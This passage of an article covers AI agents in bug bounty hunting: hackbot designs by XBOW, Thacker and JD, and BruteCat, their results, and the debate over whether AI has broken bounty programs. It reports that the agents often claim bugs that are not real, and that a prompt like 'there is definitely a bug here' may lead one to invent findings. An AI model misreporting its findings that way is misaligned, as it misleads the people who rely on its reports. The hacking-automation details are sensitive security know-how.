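The program has since changed its policy and rewards, and two members of its team, Darby Hopkins and Michael Cote, discussed the changes in episode 159 of Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast. The episode notes list a chapter on the changes but give no details, so it's unclear from them whether any concerned AI. The episode also included more than half an hour of advice on avoiding downgrades.

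Adobe's offer used a broader definition of an AI bug. Its first 10% bonus was for any AI vulnerability that fits the OWASP LLM Top 10, a non-profit group's list of the main security risks in LLM applications. Prompt injection is first on that list. But the bonus was a percentage of the bounty, so researchers received it only if Adobe accepted their report and paid for it. The offer for Acrobat and Express ended on 1 April 2026, and the one for Stock and Lightroom ended on 30 June. The podcast's notes contain no exclusions for jailbreaks or wrong answers, and no reason for the bonus.

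Hunters can't count on any of these terms. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google paused its separate bounty program for open-source software in October 2026 because of a flood of AI-generated reports.

### What has Gardner said about payment?

Gardner has discussed bounty payments repeatedly on the podcast, but the public notes list his topics and almost never his opinions. In his solo episode 161, he spent about four minutes on a segment that included falling bounties at HackerOne. About a week later, he and Thacker raised the subject with HackerOne's Alex Rice in a chapter called "Decrease in Bounties". It is unclear from either set of notes whether Gardner thought the cuts were unfair, or whether they affected AI bugs.

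Other episodes dealt indirectly with severity. In a question-and-answer episode, the hosts discussed the "invisible elements" that separate a $2,000 bug from a $20,000 one. Episode 174 had about ten minutes of advice for bug bounty programs, and episode 175 covered the importance of a beautiful proof of concept, the working demonstration that goes with a report. Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast doesn't attribute any of this advice to a particular host.

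Gardner has not said publicly whether prompt injection is a vulnerability, whether jailbreaks should earn money, or how a company should price an AI bug that works only some of the time. He likes to chain small flaws together, which suggests that he would judge a report by what the whole attack achieves, as Thacker does. But a hunter can build such chains and still believe that the injection deserves its own bounty.

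## Will AI agents replace human bug hunters?

AI agents already find serious bugs in live products, and some of the hunters who run them earn a lot of money. In the best-documented cases, experienced people still built the system, chose the targets and decided what to report. Gardner has his own hackbot, but no public forecast by him has turned up. Among the podcast's hosts, Thacker has made the fullest predictions.

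### From helper to hackbot

The Critical Thinking podcast first discussed AI mostly as a tool to help human hunters. In 2023, episode 24, *AI + Hacking with Daniel Miessler and Rez0*, covered command-line shortcuts, code analysis and ways to add AI to hacking tools, though AI agents also came up. In March 2024, the hunter Jason Haddix came on partly to discuss how to fit AI into a hunter's workflow, according to the show notes.

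Thacker (2024), who later became the show's co-host, wrote in *All About Hackbots* that he had been claiming for a year that existing models could hack on their own with the right setup. He defined a hackbot as any automated system that makes meaningful use of AI to find vulnerabilities in hardened live applications. The definition doesn't limit human help, so some hackbots can need much more of it than others.

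Gardner's advice to Bugcrowd was more practical. He suggested using AI to write code and scripts, operate hacking tools faster, and analyse source code. In all three uses, AI speeds up the work, but a person still does the hunting. He also mentioned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which came out in 2025, so the interview dates from that year or later.

In June 2025, Thacker estimated in *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends* that hackbots at the time could find perhaps 1% of the vulnerabilities in a hardened application, mostly simple ones. He expected them to take over slowly, with one class of bug after another becoming hard for people to find. The turning point would be the "hackbot singularity", when running a hackbot costs less than the bounties it earns. Its owners would then run as many copies as they could, against every program. Thacker thought skilled hunters working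 with a hackbot would reach this point by the end of 2025, and that the first good team would report more than 500 real bugs that year. Critical Thinking discussed the essay on 3 July in episode 129, *Is this how Bug Bounty Ends?* (2025).

Thacker now thinks the date was about right. He has since built a hackbot with JD, a full-time cardiologist who hunts bugs as xssdoctor. Thacker and JD (2026) say in *we built a hackbot* that in December 2025 it became feasible for a skilled hacker to earn thousands of dollars in bounties from hundreds of dollars of model use. By May 2026 Gardner had a hackbot too, and the hosts compared setups in episode 175 of Critical Thinking, *Rhyno’s Hackbot Setup, Sick Bugs, and ZDI Drama*. No published description of Gardner's setup or count of its bugs has turned up.

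### How a hackbot works

A hackbot generates leads, tests them, checks the results and writes reports. XBOW, which sells automated pentests, divides this work among several agents. Its researcher Diego Jurado explained the system to Gardner and Thacker in episode 134, in August 2025. According to XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, a coordinating agent directs "solvers", each with one attack objective. A solver can write Python code, operate a browser and watch whether the target contacts an outside server. That contact is useful evidence because a model can't fabricate it. XBOW verifies each finding before reporting it. The company wants the agents to work without people, and it prioritizes reducing false alarms over finding as many bugs as possible.

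Thacker and JD had the first version of their hackbot running within three hours. They combined the "skills" (sets of instructions for particular tasks) they had each written for Claude Code. Eight hours later, it had used a quarter of their tokens, the units in which AI companies measure model use, and filled a dashboard with bug reports, most of them worthless. On their own computers, the two had been steering the agent by telling it to retry a request or look somewhere more interesting, but nobody was doing that for the cloud version.

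The bot also stopped too soon. It would spend 20 minutes on a target, accept the first plausible explanation for each failure, and quit. Thacker and JD put it in a loop that turned every result into new tasks, but then it kept going even on targets with almost nothing to attack. They solved this with a supervising agent that ends work on weak targets and encourages the bot on strong ones, with messages such as "there is definitely a bug here." Such a message may well lead the bot to invent a bug, which makes the later checks more important.

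BruteCat had the same trouble when testing Google's APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data and actions from a service. BruteCat's *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000* describes a stricter rule, under which the agent could finish only by calling a function that checked whether it had tried every endpoint (each separate operation the API offers). BruteCat later split each API into small groups of related endpoints, because a description of the whole API used up the text the model could handle at once.

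At first, both projects produced mostly junk. About 80% of the findings from Thacker and JD's agent were false, so they added a second agent whose only job was to disprove the first one's claims. The share of false findings fell to about 60%. If the second agent discarded no real bugs, 100 findings that included 20 real bugs would shrink to 50, and a person would still have to reject 30.

Early on, 90% of the findings from BruteCat's agent were junk. To make them easier for a person to check, BruteCat required the agent to attach the recorded requests behind each claim and added a button that resends them. After BruteCat spent more than a month rewriting the instructions on what counts as a bug, over half the findings were real. BruteCat replays each finding before reporting it.

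Thacker and JD's biggest improvement came from keeping the bot logged in. Without an account, it found mainly duplicates and trivial flaws. At one point, 80% of their tokens went to login pages designed to block automated browsers. They eventually set aside one ordinary computer with a normal copy of Chrome, where an agent logs in and passes the live sessions to the bots in the cloud. The security training company PentesterLab (2026) concluded from their description that most of the work of building a useful hackbot goes into the systems around the model.

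### What have hackbots found?

Thacker and JD count 126 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and rate 88 of them high or critical. Programs had accepted or were still considering 77 of the reports, had closed 35 as duplicates, and had dismissed 14. The two hunters call this an 89% true-positive rate for a system they can point at a target and leave running unattended.

That figure can't be the bot's own accuracy, because about 60% of what got past its validator was still false. Somebody, presumably Thacker or JD, must have thrown out most of the false findings before filing. The 77 also include reports under review, which a program could still reject. A duplicate at least shows that the bug was real.

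Their largest bounty was $15,000, and they publish neither their total income nor their costs. *Harnessing Harnesses, Generate Decoy Environments, Bug Bounty Singularity*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, praised the bugs but raised the question of how many top hunters have hackbots that make a profit after token costs. Profit was Thacker's test for the singularity, so his figures don't yet show that he has reached it.

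One of their finds was in a Google site for managing partner companies. The site revealed nearly 3,900 partner email domains. About 170 had expired, so the hunters registered one and signed up as that partner's administrator. Claude Code then found that one administrator could promote another to "Google Super Admin", with access to about 60,000 users. Thacker credits the find to Claude Code, JD and himself, but doesn't say who thought of buying a domain.

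BruteCat reports earning $500,000 in Google bounties from less than three months of AI testing. Google paid $20,000 for one of the bugs, in which an interface to Google Voice gave out users' phone numbers without checking who made the request.

Much of BruteCat's work came before the AI agent started. BruteCat and a friend searched more than 60,000 Android app packages for the keys that open Google's APIs. They used the keys to get technical descriptions of over 1,500 APIs, many of them internal. BruteCat also knew from earlier research how Google's servers respond to different kinds of bad requests, and translated the servers' cryptic error messages for the agent. Once the system worked, only the supply of keys limited what it could find.

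These results show that an earlier view of what hackbots do well is out of date. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* reported that they were good at finding flaws with clear inputs and outputs, while individual researchers found most of the high-impact bugs. Many of the 2026 finds were access control failures, in which a server gives one user another user's data. Finding these requires some idea of who should be allowed to see what, but an agent with two accounts can test for many of them mechanically by using one to request the other's data.

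### The argument that AI killed bug bounty

Episode 173 of Critical Thinking, *Bug Bounty is Dead and AI Killed it*, came out in May 2026. *Bug bounty programs under AI pressure* (2026), by the security company Positive Technologies, summarizes the discussion without distinguishing between the hosts. According to this summary, they argued roughly as follows. AI makes reports easy to produce, so programs receive more than they can check, and some cut back. Companies can buy an automated pentest for $100 to $500, far less than a typical bounty, and their own teams use AI to remove easy bugs before release. Small bugs therefore become less valuable to companies, and proving that a possible bug is real replaces finding one as the main skill.

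The surge in reports is well documented. Holt (2026), writing for the bounty platform Intigriti in *A(I) future of Bug Bounty*, dates the first noticeable AI-written reports to around March 2025. In August 2026, the podcast The Security Table discussed Bugcrowd's report that submissions had quadrupled in three weeks. Thacker (2026), in *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty*, had predicted in February that bug submissions across all platforms would double over the year.

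Programs differ on the quality of the many reports they now receive. At curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, the share of valid reports fell from one in six to one in twenty, according to AI Security Ops' *AI and Bug Bounties*, and curl stopped paying bounties. Jackson writes in *Bug bounty isn’t dead, but the old model is breaking* that Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, also dropped its bounty.

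Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by contrast, describes an increase in both worthless reports and real bugs found by machines. Both accounts could be accurate, because experts have been examining curl for decades and newer products probably have more bugs left to find. Even if the share of valid reports stays the same, a program that gets ten times as many reports has ten times as much checking to do.

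The argument based on cheap pentests is weaker, because customers pay for a pentest even if it finds nothing. Positive Technologies also reports that the cheapest services are mostly wrappers around well-known models and vary in quality.

Companies' own testing is probably a bigger threat to hunters. Thacker predicted that companies would run coding agents on their own products, and that bug reports to bounty programs would dwindle in the year or two after 2026. A company has its own source code, which outsiders often lack, and PentesterLab describes a test that suggests how much this could help. Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, software for managing network addresses. An autonomous hacking agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours. A model running on local hardware found it every time when a simple program made it read the code file by file. A company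 could repeat this kind of review after every significant change to its software.

Google's rewards have moved in the direction the hosts describe. Positive Technologies reports that Google significantly cut rewards for low- and medium-severity bugs in its Android and Chrome programs, but doesn't give amounts. Google's announcement, linked in the episode notes, connects the changes with AI in its title, "Evolving the Android & Chrome VRPs for the AI Era". Such cuts probably hurt beginners most, since they tend to start with small bugs.

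Some platforms may start charging hunters to submit reports. HackenProof, another bounty platform, tried a $5 submission fee, and low-quality reports fell by about 80%. That figure comes from the episode summary, and the hosts probably got it from a post on X that the episode notes link to as "Paid Submissions?". A hunter with one valid report in 20 would pay $100 in fees for each valid one, which a decent bounty easily covers. Someone who submits hundreds of invented bugs would lose money. The 80% figure doesn't show how many good reports the fee also discouraged.

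The hosts' last point, that validation is now the core skill, fits what happened to both hackbots. But people may not keep that work for long. Thacker and JD already use an agent for part of it, and HackerOne's *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* calls validation a core capability that the platform must offer itself. PentesterLab describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber on zlib, a compression library. The model built its own tests, caused a crash, and then worked out that the crash was unlikely to be reachable in practice.

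### The dispute over hunters' reports

A bug report explains how its author found and exploited a flaw, so it is good training material for a hackbot. In early 2026 some hunters suspected HackerOne of training its pentesting agents on their private reports. If so, they would be helping to train a competitor that could find the same kinds of bugs first. Gardner touched on the questions about HackerOne in episode 161, according to Critical Thinking. A week later, on 19 February, he and Thacker put them to Alex Rice in episode 162.

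The episode notes link to a clause in HackerOne's general terms that lets the company use confidential information to improve its services, including "to train AI models", as long as this doesn't disclose the information to unauthorized third parties. The clause doesn't show that HackerOne has trained anything on hunters' reports. It seems to protect a customer's secrets better than a hunter's methods, because a model could learn a technique from a report about one company and use it on another without revealing anything about the first.

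The conversation with Rice included about 16 minutes on the AI terms, 13 on the pentesting agents and nearly six on selling data. His answers aren't in the notes, and no public transcript has turned up, so it is unclear whether he ruled out training on reports or whether Gardner was satisfied.

The hosts returned to the subject in episode 173, in a chapter called "The Great Training Data Debate". The episode's notes link to Anthropic's page on whether it trains its models on users' data. Hunters who work with Claude have reason to ask, since they show it their methods before filing a report.

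### What is left for hunters?

In March 2026, Thacker expected people to stay involved for "at least a couple years". In *The Agentic Hacking Era*, Thacker (2026) reported finding 15 vulnerabilities in six weeks of hacking with agents, most of them high or critical. He argued that beginners couldn't simply copy him, because Claude often labels something a critical bug when it isn't, and an experienced hunter can quickly tell. But he thought beginners could make money for the next couple of months. He recommended the open-source Caido add-on he had helped build, partly because it lets a person check an agent's work.

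In the 2025 essay, he sees longer-term hope in the huge amounts of new code AI is producing, which give hunters more to attack. He also thinks companies will still need people to find strange bugs that depend on obscure knowledge. But he expects bug bounty "as we know it" to die one day, and suggests hunters may then run hacking agents, start security companies or leave the field.

The Critical Thinking podcast was less cheerful by June 2026. The notes for episode 179, *Maintaining Motivation in Post-AI Bug Bounty World*, describe a "trying time for Bug Bounty", and its chapters cover community, sharing successes and "Using AI with Passion".

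In October, Gardner and colleagues released episode 195, with the hunter Frans Rosén, on the "AI Age of Bug Bounty". In a published excerpt, a speaker not named in the transcript argues that detailed knowledge of how bugs arise still matters because it lets a hunter ask the model the right questions. BruteCat's results support this, since the AI sent the requests but BruteCat knew which undocumented parts of Google to send them to.

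Beginners don't have that knowledge yet. The hosts of episode 173 pointed out that AI also makes it easier to learn and train. But hunters have usually learned by finding easy bugs, which companies and hackbots are increasingly likely to find first.
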